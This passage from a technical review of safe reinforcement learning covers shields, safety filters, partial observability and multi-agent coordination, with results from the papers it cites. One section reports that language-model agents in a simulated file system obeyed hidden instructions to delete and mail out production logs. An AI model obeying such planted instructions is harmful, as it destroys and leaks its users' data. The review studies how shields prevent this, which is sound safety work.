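Goodall and Belardinelli ran two algorithms of this kind on ten simulated control tasks. With constrained policy optimization, between 90% and 99.5% of runs were safe at the end of training on eight tasks, and all were safe on the other two. With PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes violations and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, no run was safe on four of the tasks. Some of these violations may have occurred because the algorithm exceeded its limit rather than because the limit allowed them, but either cause is a problem for a user who needs every run to be safe.

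The unsafe policies often received more reward. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed. PPO-Lagrangian scored 171 with 81% of runs safe, while a shielded policy scored 31 with all runs safe. A constraint that only has to hold on average lets the learner accept a few failures in exchange for more reward. This is reasonable when the constraint limits energy use or wear, but much harder to defend when it is meant to prevent collisions.

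### When the internal state leaves out what matters

A filter needs a state to check, and a robot that works from camera images may not have one that an engineer has defined. The robot can instead learn a state with a latent world model. In this model, an encoder network compresses the observations into a short list of numbers called the latent state, and a second network predicts how each action will change it. A classifier then labels latent states as safe or unsafe, and the filter uses these labels.

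Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied what happens when the images do not show the quantity that matters for safety. An engineer who includes temperature among the state variables can estimate it, with an error margin, even without a thermometer. But a latent state learned from colour images may not represent temperature at all, in which case it provides no estimate to which an error margin could apply.

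A controller's latent state can fall short in two ways. In an estimation gap, the latent state does not determine whether the system is currently safe. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows a failure once it has happened but does not allow the system to foresee it.

One experiment tested the estimation gap with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep it below 72 °C. One filter used only a colour camera, and another also used a thermal camera. In 20 trials each, the filter with both cameras always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to do so in 85% of trials.

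To test the prediction gap, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows spilled rice clearly but can't show what is inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only the camera gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so only once.

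Ordinary accuracy scores hid much of this. A simple classifier using the encoded colour images of the wax was right 87% of the time, but most moments in the data were safe. When safe and unsafe moments counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, not far above guessing. Kim and colleagues propose a more sensitive measure, the mutual information between the observation and the safety label. As a fraction of its maximum, this was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for thermal images.

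For the rice, the colour images scored 0.96 on this measure, because the measure concerns only the present and a spill is easy to see. Detecting the prediction gap required a different test, in which the model predicted 16 steps ahead without new images. Even then, overall scores with and without touch were nearly identical (0.991 and 0.988 on a scale up to 1). The difference was clear only in cases where the two models disagreed, which a designer without the touch sensor could not identify. In those cases, the model with touch was right about three times in four.

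The remedies differ too. For the wax, the researchers trained a model to take in only colour images but reproduce the thermal images as well, so the robot didn't need a thermal camera when in use.

| Input in use | Trained to reproduce | Pan lifted | Mean thermal brightness when the filter intervened (limit 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.59 |
| Colour | Colour and thermal | 100% | 0.52 |
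| Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | 100% | 0.70 |

The extra training did not add information about the current temperature to the images, and the mutual information stayed low at 0.15. The training seems to have helped the model learn that lifting the pan cools the wax. The robot then intervened early and at widely varying temperatures, which is sensible when the remedy is known but the distance to the temperature limit is not. The filter trained only on colour images also intervened before the limit on average, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was.

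For the rice, the researchers kept the model and recalibrated the threshold at which the robot stops, using a conformal method with a target of 12% missed spills. The new threshold was a predicted failure probability of 0.02 for the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. Both versions then spilled from a full bottle in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, where tipping is harmless, the robot completed the movement in 60% of trials with touch and 18% with only the camera. Calibration corrected the model's optimism, but the robot stopped unnecessarily more often without touch.

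The hidden quantities in this study were temperature and the contents of a bottle, not other agents, but the distinction also applies fairly well to traffic. If a car must stay two metres from any cyclist and a van hides one, the car cannot tell from its images whether it is breaking the rule. If a driver in full view is about to turn across the car's path, the images will show the collision when it happens but may not allow the car to predict it.

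### Data from drivers who saw more than the sensors

Hidden variables cause a further problem for models learned from recorded human driving. The driver may have reacted to something the sensors did not record. The same visible scene and action then lead to different outcomes in the data than they would with a controller that cannot see what the driver saw.

Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, work this out for a visible state x, an action u and a hidden variable w. In the recorded data, the probability of reaching x′ is

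P_offline(x′|x,u) = E[P(x′|x,u,w)·π_b(u|x,w)] / E[π_b(u|x,w)],

where π_b is the recorded driver's policy and the averages are over w given x. When a controller that cannot see w takes the action, the probability is simply E[P(x′|x,u,w)]. The data weight each hidden condition by how often the driver chose that action in it.

An icy road can illustrate their numerical example. Half the time there is ice, which the driver can see but the sensors can't detect. She always brakes on ice and drives on half the time when the road is dry. Driving on is always safe on a dry road and safe with probability 0.1 on ice. She drives on only when the road is dry, so the recordings suggest that driving on is safe with probability 1. For a controller that can't detect the ice, the true probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

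The ranking of the actions also changes. In the example, braking is safe with probability 0.9 on the dry road and 1 on ice, which averages to 0.97 in the recordings and 0.95 for the new controller. A controller that picked whichever action was safer in the recordings would drive on. More recordings of the same driver would not help, because the estimate would converge to the wrong number.

Jing and Nakahira show that a designer can still certify something without identifying how the hidden variable affects the car. Choose any reference policy π. Let Q(x,t,u) be the probability of staying safe until the end of the episode if the car takes action u at time t and then follows π, averaged over the hidden variable. The certificate permits u if

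Q(x,t,u) ≥ the average of Q(x,t,U) over the actions U that π would choose.

The car may thus take any action that is at least as safe as the average action of the reference policy, π. Under this rule, the expected probability of staying safe never falls from one step to the next. If π's probability of staying safe is above 1 − ε at the start of the episode, then at every later time the probability of staying safe from then on, if π took over, is at least 1 − ε. This probability is calculated at the start of the episode, so it averages over the good and bad situations the car could have reached by then.

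A permitted action always exists, because the best action is at least as good as the average one, but it may not be safe. In a state where every action ends in a crash, all the values are zero and the inequality still holds.

The remaining task is to estimate Q from the biased recordings. One route needs a mediator, an observable quantity m through which the action has its entire effect. Brake-line pressure might serve, if pressing the pedal slows the car only by raising the pressure, and if the road surface does not affect the pressure itself. A result from causal inference, the front-door formula, then recovers the correct probability from recorded quantities alone:

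P_online(x′|x,u) = Σ_m P(m|x,u) Σ_u′ P(x′|x,u′,m)·P(u′|x).

All the terms on the right come from the recordings. The inner sum averages over the actions the driver might have taken, which removes the link between her choice and the ice.

The certificate also assumes that, given the present visible state, the hidden variable is independent of the past. This may be acceptable for patches of ice, but it fits hidden people badly. A child who ran behind a bus two seconds ago is probably still there, and the earlier images are evidence of that. The designer would have to include a record of those images in the visible state.

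The test was a small driving simulation with hidden slipperiness, a varying speed limit and ten time steps. Controllers had to stay safe with a probability of at least 0.8. The certified controller met this requirement, while a barrier-function controller based on the recorded statistics did not. However, the researchers gave the certified controller a correct Q instead of estimating it from the recordings. The simulation therefore supports the rule for choosing actions but does not test the harder step of estimating Q.

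### Uncertainty in the model of the dynamics

Goodall and Belardinelli include an explicit measure of uncertainty in their model of the machine's dynamics, where condition 3 requires it. They don't know the dynamics in advance, so they learn them with Gaussian processes, a regression method that returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. The variance is larger far from the data. The policy is still an arbitrary neural network with no confidence measure of its own.

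The designer supplies a backup controller and an invariant set, a region where the backup can keep the machine indefinitely. At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the machine took the policy's action once and then followed the backup for N steps. It calculates an ellipsoid around each predicted state, meant to contain the true state with probability 1 − ε_t. If all the ellipsoids lie within the safe region and the last one within the invariant set, the machine takes the policy's action. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

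The guarantee adds up the failure probabilities of the individual steps. If they sum to ε over an episode, the machine stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε_t = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 steps, for example, the bound is 0.90. It rests on these assumptions:

- The backup really keeps the machine inside the invariant set, and the machine starts there.
- The dynamics and the backup controller are smooth enough that small changes have small effects, and the designer knows the size of the disturbances and the sensor noise.
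- The Gaussian process is well calibrated, which holds with probability 1 − δ.
- The predicted distributions stay close to normal over all N steps.

At the end of training, every shielded run on all ten tasks was safe, while the bounds ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. But violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process was calibrated, when a learning robot has the least data and most needs protection.

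The results also depended heavily on the backup controller. In the hardest task, a simulated one-legged robot with an 11-dimensional state had to hop forward. The shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the backup controller alone kept the robot upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup and the size of the invariant set. Their method covers moving obstacles if the dynamics are known, but they leave obstacles with unknown dynamics as an open problem. Pedestrians and other drivers have unknown dynamics.

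### A certificate for every controller behind the filter

The most recent method applies the same division of labour to software. AI agents built on language models issue tool calls, such as reading or deleting a file, and some calls cannot be undone. Companies replace the underlying models every few months, so a proof about one model is soon obsolete. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, posted in October, Baheri and Wei (2026) instead certify the filter for every controller that respects it.

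They describe the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether someone has confirmed the change. Each combination of facts is a state s, and the shield lists the permitted actions D(s) for each state. One action, HALT, is always permitted and hands control to a human. If the transition probabilities were known, the worst chance of reaching an unsafe state within k steps would follow from

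V_k(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′|s,a)·V_{k−1}(s′),

with V equal to 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. The maximum covers every controller, including one that remembers the whole conversation or acts at random.

The probabilities are in fact unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and allow for error. For each state and action, they consider all distributions whose total difference from the estimate is at most

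β = √((2/n)·ln((2^k − 2)·R/δ)),

where n is the number of logged cases used, k here is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs and δ is the allowed chance that the logs mislead. The calculation of V then uses the most dangerous distribution within that distance. With two possible outcomes, 100 pairs and δ = 0.05, a thousand cases give β = 0.13. An outcome that never occurred in those thousand cases then still gets a probability of up to 0.064. If too few cases are available, the method allows any distribution over the possible outcomes.

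The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every controller restricted to permitted actions reaches an unsafe state with probability no higher than the calculated bound. It requires that the listed facts capture everything relevant from the past, that the designer has listed every possible outcome of each action, that HALT is always safe, and that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever takes it.

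In a small grid world where the true probabilities were known, the certified risk was 0.072 and the exact worst-case risk was 0.009. The certificate was therefore correct but conservative, and the shield forbade about half of the available actions. The certificate remained correct in all 100 repetitions with fresh logs at each of two sample sizes.

A simulated file system provided a more practical test. Seven controllers, six of them language models, ran 150 episodes each, and some episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0 to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. The largest model, when unshielded, obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 episodes that contained it. Its success rate on the actual task was 55.3% with or without the shield. The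 smallest model always began with a forbidden action when run without randomness, and it never completed a task, although the shield kept it safe.

Two of the assumptions are much harder to meet on a road. Stopping is not always safe, as with the car stranded across a busy lane. Other people also respond to who is driving, whereas a file system handles a delete command the same way whichever program sent it. For example, people may cut in more often once they learn that a certain kind of car always gives way.

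### When the stated confidence is wrong

An uncertainty estimate is itself the output of a model, and it can be wrong. A wrong estimate may be worse than none, because people and machines act on it. Baheri and Wei built one shield that allowed for error in its estimated probabilities and another that treated them as exact. Both used the same logs, which came from a competent agent that had never triggered the hazards. The shield that treated the estimates as exact therefore gave the hazards a probability of zero, certified a risk of zero and forbade nothing, and an adversarial controller behind it caused harm every time. The shield that allowed for error forbade 4.2% of the state-action pairs and prevented the harm.

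That comparison favours measuring uncertainty, but only uncertainty due to limited data. In the icy road example, a standard confidence interval around the recorded safe probability of 1 narrows with every additional recording, while the true value stays at 0.55. The interval correctly describes the sampling error but does not account for the bias, so more data makes the system more confident in the wrong value. Detecting the problem requires either an additional measurement or an assumption about what the driver could see.

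Distribution shift can have a similar effect. Mao and colleagues describe how small errors in forecast images accumulate until the images no longer resemble the training data. A safety evaluator calibrated on the original images then loses its calibration, so they adapt it during operation. The uncertainty measure is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where there is most reason to have one.

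Even a mathematical bound may be less exact than it looks. The published Gaussian-process algorithm sets the size of its ellipsoids from a one-dimensional normal distribution. With ε_t = 10⁻⁵ and a two-dimensional state, an ellipse of that size fails to contain the true state with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about eleven times the stated rate. The one-dimensional figure is correct for a single straight boundary, so the error depends on the shape of the safe region.

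An overconfident uncertainty estimate can cause a crash if the controller can use it to reduce its safety margin. If the estimate can only add to a margin that is already safe in the worst case, overconfidence leaves the original margin in place. This restriction keeps the worst-case guarantee but gives up the main practical benefit of measuring uncertainty, which is driving faster when conditions are good. A designer who wants that benefit has to rely on the estimate, and needs evidence that it is well calibrated in the conditions where the machine will use it.

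## Can a shield keep a learning agent safe when it does not know the true state?

The proof that a filter works for any policy assumed that the filter has access to the system's true state. Under partial observability, the same argument works for a filter that uses the belief support, the set of all states the system might be in. Carr and colleagues combined such filters with deep reinforcement learning. Their filters are shields, whose permitted actions are computed in advance from a finite model.

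### Tracking the possible states

The shield starts with the set B of states in which the system could begin. When the agent takes action a and receives observation z, the shield updates the set. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, write the new set as

B′ = {s′ : P(s′|s,a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z|s′) > 0}.

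The shield finds every state that action a could lead to from a state in B, then keeps those that could have produced the observation z.

An action must not lead to a bad state from any state in B. It must also lead, whatever the agent observes next, to a support from which the agent can keep avoiding bad states. One way to find these supports is to start with all supports that contain no bad state and repeatedly remove any support in which every action might lead outside the remaining ones.

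A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports. The smallest model in the 2022 experiments has 37 states and therefore about 137 billion possible supports, although most can never occur. The researchers computed each shield in between 2 and 167 seconds using a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of logical conditions.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot has to travel along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4. A second robot switches between cell 3 and a loading bay beside it at every step. The delivery robot is in cell 1 and sees only the cell directly ahead, so the support contains two states, one with the second robot in cell 3 and one with it in the bay.

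Moving to cell 2 is safe in both states, and from there the delivery robot can see cell 3. If cell 3 is occupied, only one state is possible, and the support shrinks to that state. The second robot will be in the bay one step later, so the shield lets the delivery robot move into cell 3. The shield then forbids waiting there, because the second robot is about to return. If cell 3 is empty when the delivery robot first sees it, the second robot is about to arrive, so the shield makes the delivery robot wait one step.

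Now suppose a pallet blocks cell 4 and the delivery robot cannot reverse. If it moves into cell 3 at the right moment, it still avoids an immediate collision, but it cannot leave before the second robot comes back. The shield therefore forbids the move.

The method becomes very cautious if the second robot occasionally stays put, say once in a thousand steps. The second robot might then be in cell 3 at the next step no matter where the delivery robot last saw it, so the shield never lets the delivery robot cross. The result would be the same if the second robot stayed put half the time, because the update depends only on whether a transition is possible.

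### What the shield needs and what it guarantees

The designer has to know which transitions are possible and which observations each state can produce, but not how probable they are. If this information is correct, an agent that takes only actions the shield permits never enters a bad state. The proof does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds both during and after training.

When a shield only has to avoid bad states, its model may include transitions that never happen, but omitting any that can happen invalidates the proof. Extra transitions make the shield more cautious but not less safe, so a designer who doesn't know whether the second robot can stop should assume that it can.

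Carr and colleagues mostly use a stronger kind of shield, which also keeps the agent out of states from which it could no longer reach its goal. This shield needs a model with exactly the right transitions, because a transition that doesn't really exist might be the only apparent route to the goal. If the agent also keeps trying all the permitted actions, it reaches the goal with probability 1, but the theorem sets no limit on how many steps this takes.

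### Experiments in six grid worlds

The 2022 experiments used six simulated grid worlds with up to 5,976 states. In three (Avoid, Evade and Intercept), the agent had to avoid or catch other robots it could see only some of the time. In Obstacle, it crossed a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it was. In Refuel, a rover with noisy position and battery readings had to avoid running out of fuel, and in Rocks, the agent had to tell valuable rocks from dangerous ones. The researchers tested five learning algorithms but reported violation counts only for REINFORCE, over 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation.

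| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

These figures are averages over the six worlds. Without a shield, the agent broke the safety rule in 63% of its training episodes. The zeros for the shielded agent follow from the theorem, since the simulated worlds matched the model exactly. They confirm that the program works but don't show how often a model of a real street would be accurate.

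Giving the agent the shield's information was much less effective than enforcing the shield. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that received the support and the list of permitted actions as additional inputs did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the plain observation. Another unshielded agent, unsure of its position, estimated the value of moving south at 784 and of moving west at 733. It moved south, although this risked a collision from some of its possible positions, and soon crashed.

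The shield often sped up learning too. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one survived and reached the goal after about 47. The shielded agent therefore found the reward much earlier in training. In Evade, the shield raised the random agent's chance of reaching the goal only from about 1% to 8%, and the trained agent improved only slightly. Collisions there were rare even without the shield, and the shield often permitted every action.

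In Refuel, the shield reduced performance when episodes were very short, because the shielded rover turned back to recharge and ran out of time. An unshielded rover could reach the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery.

Removing the shield ended the guarantee, but it made a large difference whether the researchers removed it suddenly or gradually. After a sudden removal, the agent had little experience of what happens when it takes a forbidden action. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent received a few penalties while the shield still protected it most of the time. The five remaining violations might be acceptable where a violation does little harm, but not where it means hitting a pedestrian.

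### Splitting a large shield into parts

The number of supports limits the method to small models. In the 2025 work, Carr and colleagues divide the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a smaller shield for each. Each part includes the cells just across its border so that its shield can check moves that leave the part. At run time, each shield checks the possible states in its part, and the agent may take only the actions that all the shields permit.

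Computing a shield for a 401-state maze as a whole exceeded the time limit of 100,000 seconds, but computing it in parts of at most 145 states took 1,605 seconds. The largest model solved as a whole had 10,368 states, and the largest of known size solved in parts had 49,235, about five times as many. One version of Evade was probably larger, but its full size is missing because the computation timed out. The 2025 paper claims that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier model-based methods could, which is more than the published sizes show.

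Agents with the divided shield had no violations. During training, they reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with the undivided shield. After training, both groups reached it in 95% of runs. The counts for unshielded agents may not come from new runs, because they are identical to the 2022 counts even though the set of environments is different.

Carr and colleagues acknowledge that, as with the undivided shield, wrong transitions in the model can lead to violations and the number of steps to the goal has no upper bound. The theorem about avoiding bad states also doesn't ensure that the small shields always have a permitted action in common. If the agent might be in either of two quadrants, one shield could permit only moving left and the other only moving right.

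### An opponent with its own choices

A POMDP models other agents as moving according to fixed probabilities, but a driver makes choices. A support-based shield can still keep the agent out of bad states if the model includes every move the driver could make, because the shield already requires safety after every possible transition. Ensuring that the agent reaches a goal is harder, because an opponent may block a doorway forever, while a robot that moves at random will eventually leave it.

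*Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) models the opponent as a second player who sees everything and may follow any strategy. The controlled agent sees only part of the state. It must never reach a bad state, whatever the opponent does, and should collect as much reward as possible. As with POMDPs, finding the best policy is undecidable in general, so the paper restricts the problem with two assumptions.

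In one example, a drone delivers building materials while staying close enough to a balloon to communicate with it. The drone can see its position relative to the balloon but doesn't know where it is in the town. The first assumption is that the opponent's moves, here the balloon's, do not affect the reward. The balloon can change the relative position but not the drone's location in the town, which determines whether the drone makes its delivery. The second assumption is that the agent fully observes everything that matters for safety, which here is the relative position.

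A solver first considers only the visible, safety-relevant part of the problem and finds all the actions that are safe against every strategy of the balloon. It then ignores the balloon and looks for the most rewarding policy that uses only these actions. The resulting policy is safe even if the balloon's operator knows everything and wants the drone to fail.

This works for a driver in plain view whose intentions are unknown, provided that her moves do not affect the reward. The second assumption rules out a cyclist hidden behind a van, since the cyclist's position matters for safety and the agent can't observe it. (With several controlled agents, each needs its own shield, which the next section covers.)

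### When perception can be wrong

A support-based shield relies on the designer knowing which observations each state can produce. A neural network that turns camera images into observations may occasionally produce almost any observation in any state.

Suppose the delivery robot's detector is wrong about cell 3 in 1% of images, whichever state the cell is in. If the model includes these errors, no reading can rule out either state, so the shield never lets the robot cross. If the model leaves them out, one wrong reading can remove the true state from the support, and the shield may then permit a collision.

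Two recent methods use labelled data to find a compromise between these extremes. Both were tested on an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The model has 15 ordinary states, one for each combination of five sideways positions and three headings, and the aircraft fails if it strays or turns too far.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the network's single state estimate with a set of states. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues use conformal prediction (explained in a later section) to make the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability 1 − α. They also compute a shield for an aircraft that always knows its state. This shield permits an action if some policy could then keep the probability of failure over the next few steps at or below a limit λ. The aircraft with the camera may take an action only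 if this shield permits it in every state in the set.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a guarantee over several steps only for the aircraft that knows its state. If it starts safely and always has a permitted action, its probability of failing within H steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^H.

With λ = 0.1, the bound is 41% after 5 steps and 96% after 30. For the aircraft with the camera, the paper leaves even the one-step guarantee to future work. The sets contain the true state with probability 1 − α only if the images in use resemble those used for calibration, but the shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images it sees. Even if the sets had the right coverage at every step, a 0.5% chance of missing the true state at each step could add up to as much as 15% over 30 steps.

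The experiments used 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft, and a computer calculated the outcome probabilities for runs of up to 30 steps. With a higher coverage probability, the aircraft failed less often but more often got stuck with no permitted action. At 95% coverage, it completed more runs than an aircraft whose shield relied on the network's single answer. At 99% and above, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

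### Intervals for the error rates

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, keep a history of observations and track probabilities as well as possibilities. They assume the dynamics are known exactly and estimate only the perception errors. For each true state s, they count how often the network gives each output o and calculate a confidence interval for the probability Z(o|s). They make the intervals wide enough that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, all of them contain the true probabilities at once.

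These intervals can be wide. With 16 states (including failure) and 16 outputs, there are 256 intervals, so each may be wrong with probability at most 0.05/256, or about 0.0002. By the interval formula, an output that never occurred in 100 images of a state could still have a probability of up to 8.8%. With 1,000 images, this upper bound falls to 0.9%.

The shield then calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state, and updates them after every action and observation. Scarbro and Mangal's numerical example can be applied to a second robot that is parked either in the bay or in cell 3. Before the new reading, the probability that it is in the bay is between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports that cell 3 is empty. It gives this report with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the robot is in the bay, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is in cell 3. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability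 that the robot is in the bay is now

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. The shield permits an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability β, even in the worst case. With β = 0.6, the robot has to wait. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would calculate 0.73 and let it cross.

The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, H. Suppose that the system starts in a safe set and that an acceptable action keeps it there with probability of at least γ. If it takes only permitted actions, then, with the chosen confidence in the data, it stays in the safe set for H steps with probability of at least

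(βγ)^H.

In the taxiing test, γ was 1 and H was 20. With β = 0.95, the lower bound on the probability of avoiding failure is 0.36, and the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs. To guarantee a 99% probability over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.9995, and with noisy perception few actions would pass the shield.

The error rates are estimated separately for each state, so the guarantee does not depend on which states the controller visits. This is an advantage over the conformal method. But the intervals account only for sampling error, so if all the labelled images show a dry taxiway, the error rates in rain may lie outside the intervals.

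Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields in simulation, with 200 runs per setting. The table shows each shield at the threshold that gave the fewest failures.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed / stuck | Obstacle maze: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% / 91.5% | about 1–2% / 98–99% |
| One probability per state, from history | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52% |
| Bounds on each probability, from history | 25.5% / 21.5% | 6% / 80% |
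| Belief support | almost all runs blocked | about 1–2% / 98–99% |

The bounds led to fewer failures than single probabilities did, but the share of maze runs that finished safely fell from 32% to 14%. The support-based shield treats a state with a probability of 49% the same as one with a probability of 0.01%, and in the taxiing model it found no support from which it could guarantee safety. It still failed occasionally in the maze, perhaps because its model omitted observations that the test could produce.

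In the test of balancing a pole on a cart, each observation nearly identified the state, which left little uncertainty for the additional machinery to handle. With every shield that could run, 97–99% of runs finished safely. Calculating the bounds was too slow for this task and for the other test, a version of Refuel with 344 states.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shield with bounds to the conformal shield on a second set of taxiing data. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5%, and finished safely in only 2%. The shield with bounds failed more often, in 32% of runs, but got stuck in 46% and finished safely in 22%. The conformal shield uses only the latest image and treats every state in its set as equally important, so it cannot use earlier images to rule out a state or give it less weight.

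## What can several agents guarantee when each sees only part of the scene?

When several controlled robots act at once, even a shield that knows the state perfectly may not keep them safe, because the safety of one robot's move can depend on what another does at the same moment. Suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of an empty cell and can't communicate. Each can enter the cell or wait. Of the four joint actions (one action per robot), only the one in which both enter is unsafe.

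A central computer controlling both robots could permit all three safe joint actions. Two separate shields can't, because if each robot's list of permitted actions includes "go", nothing prevents both from going. One robot's list therefore has to exclude "go" in advance, whether or not the other robot needs the cell.

In general, if robot 1 chooses freely from a set U₁ and robot 2 from a set U₂, any pair in the product U₁ × U₂ can occur, so every pair in it must be safe. The three safe pairs in the example don't form a product. The largest safe products are {go, wait} × {wait} and {wait} × {go, wait}, and each contains two of the three pairs.

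*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how projecting a central shield naively onto individual agents can lose the information they need to coordinate. If a designer gives each of two robots every action that appears in some safe pair of actions, both may go at once. If she gives each robot only the actions that are safe whatever the other does, both wait forever.

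How many safe joint actions are lost when a shield is split among agents depends on the safety rule. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mention a rule that an even number of agents must pick a given action. With three agents who can each pick it or not, four of the eight joint actions are safe. But any agent with a free choice could make the number odd, so the agents have to settle on one of these four beforehand.

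The robots can take turns giving way. If their clocks are synchronised, robot 1 can have priority in even seconds and robot 2 in odd ones. But at any moment one of them has to wait, and they must agree on which.

### A model for several agents, and how hard it is to solve

The general model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which extends the POMDP from the first section to n agents. Each agent has its own actions and observations. The transition probability P(s′|s,a₁,…,aₙ) depends on every agent's action, and O(o₁,…,oₙ|a₁,…,aₙ,s′) is the probability that agent 1 observes o₁, agent 2 observes o₂, and so on. All agents share one reward. A local policy maps an agent's own history of observations to an action, and a joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. A designer can compute the joint policy on one computer beforehand, but each agent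 must then act only on its own observations.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proves that, for two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K over T steps. Both K and T are given, and T is smaller than the number of states. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, and a NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. For a single agent, the same problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier, and if that agent sees the full state, it is P-complete.

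With three or more agents that can't pool their observations, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if those observations together determine the state exactly.

The hard cases in the proof are in effect questions about safety. Two agents have to tile an n × n grid, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, which then names a tile for it. The reward is −1 if the answers break a rule or give different tiles for the same position, and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward is 0 only if the agents never fail for any pair of positions, which requires both to follow the same correct tiling. The problem has a short description, since 40 bits can specify a position in a grid about a million cells wide, but a policy has to name a tile for each of about a trillion positions.

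If the number of steps is unlimited, the reward problem is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly in every case. This is true even for one agent, so it isn't due to decentralisation. *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control on regular languages* (Tripakis, 2004) proves undecidability for another class of problems, in which a finite-state machine can recognise the system's possible sequences of events and each agent observes different events.

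According to *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015), an algorithm can decide whether local supervisors exist that enforce a safety rule, if that is all they have to do. The problem becomes undecidable if the system must also be nonblocking, meaning that it can always still complete its task. The decidable version is of limited use for robots, because supervisors can satisfy it by letting the system get stuck.

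Despite these results, a particular system may have a safe joint policy that is easy to find. In the shared cell, for example, it is enough for robot 2 to always wait. The results also don't rule out algorithms that always finish but sometimes miss a shield that exists. Limiting memory can make the search finite. If each local shield looks up the current observation in a fixed table, there are finitely many possible tables, and a program could in principle try them all. Checking a given set of tables is easier, since the program only has to test, in each state, whether every combination of permitted actions is safe.

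### Robots that see the same scene

Melcer and colleagues' 2022 method assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information, such as the distance and direction between two robots. Every robot can then look up the same situation, so the only remaining difficulty is that they choose their actions at the same time.

For each situation, the algorithm starts with one joint action that a central shield permits and tries to add further actions for each robot in turn. It keeps an action only if every joint action it would allow is safe. In the shared-cell example, it might start with both robots waiting, add "go" for robot 1, and then reject "go" for robot 2, which gives robot 1 the right of way. The central shield may also have a memory, which each robot has to keep track of without seeing what the others did, so the algorithm also rejects actions that would leave the memory's next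 state uncertain.

Given a correct central shield, the method always produces safe local ones, because in the worst case it can keep the single joint action it started with. It kept many more in a test where two robots had to swap places on four maps without occupying the same cell or passing through each other. Of the 25 joint actions (five actions per robot), the central shield permitted 23.30 on average and the local shields 22.07. In most relative positions the robots don't compete for a cell, so splitting the shield removes no joint actions there.

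Shielded robots had no violations in any test. Unshielded robots had up to 12.3 violations per 100 test episodes on the maps, and 115.7 in a task with momentum where they started at random places and could see only each other's relative position. The local shields in that task could infer velocity from successive positions. Neither the central nor the local shields led to consistently higher rewards.

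The environment model was the weak point. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had an accurate one. Their central shield for the two robots had 71,130 states before they removed duplicate and unreachable ones, and the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### Robots that see different things

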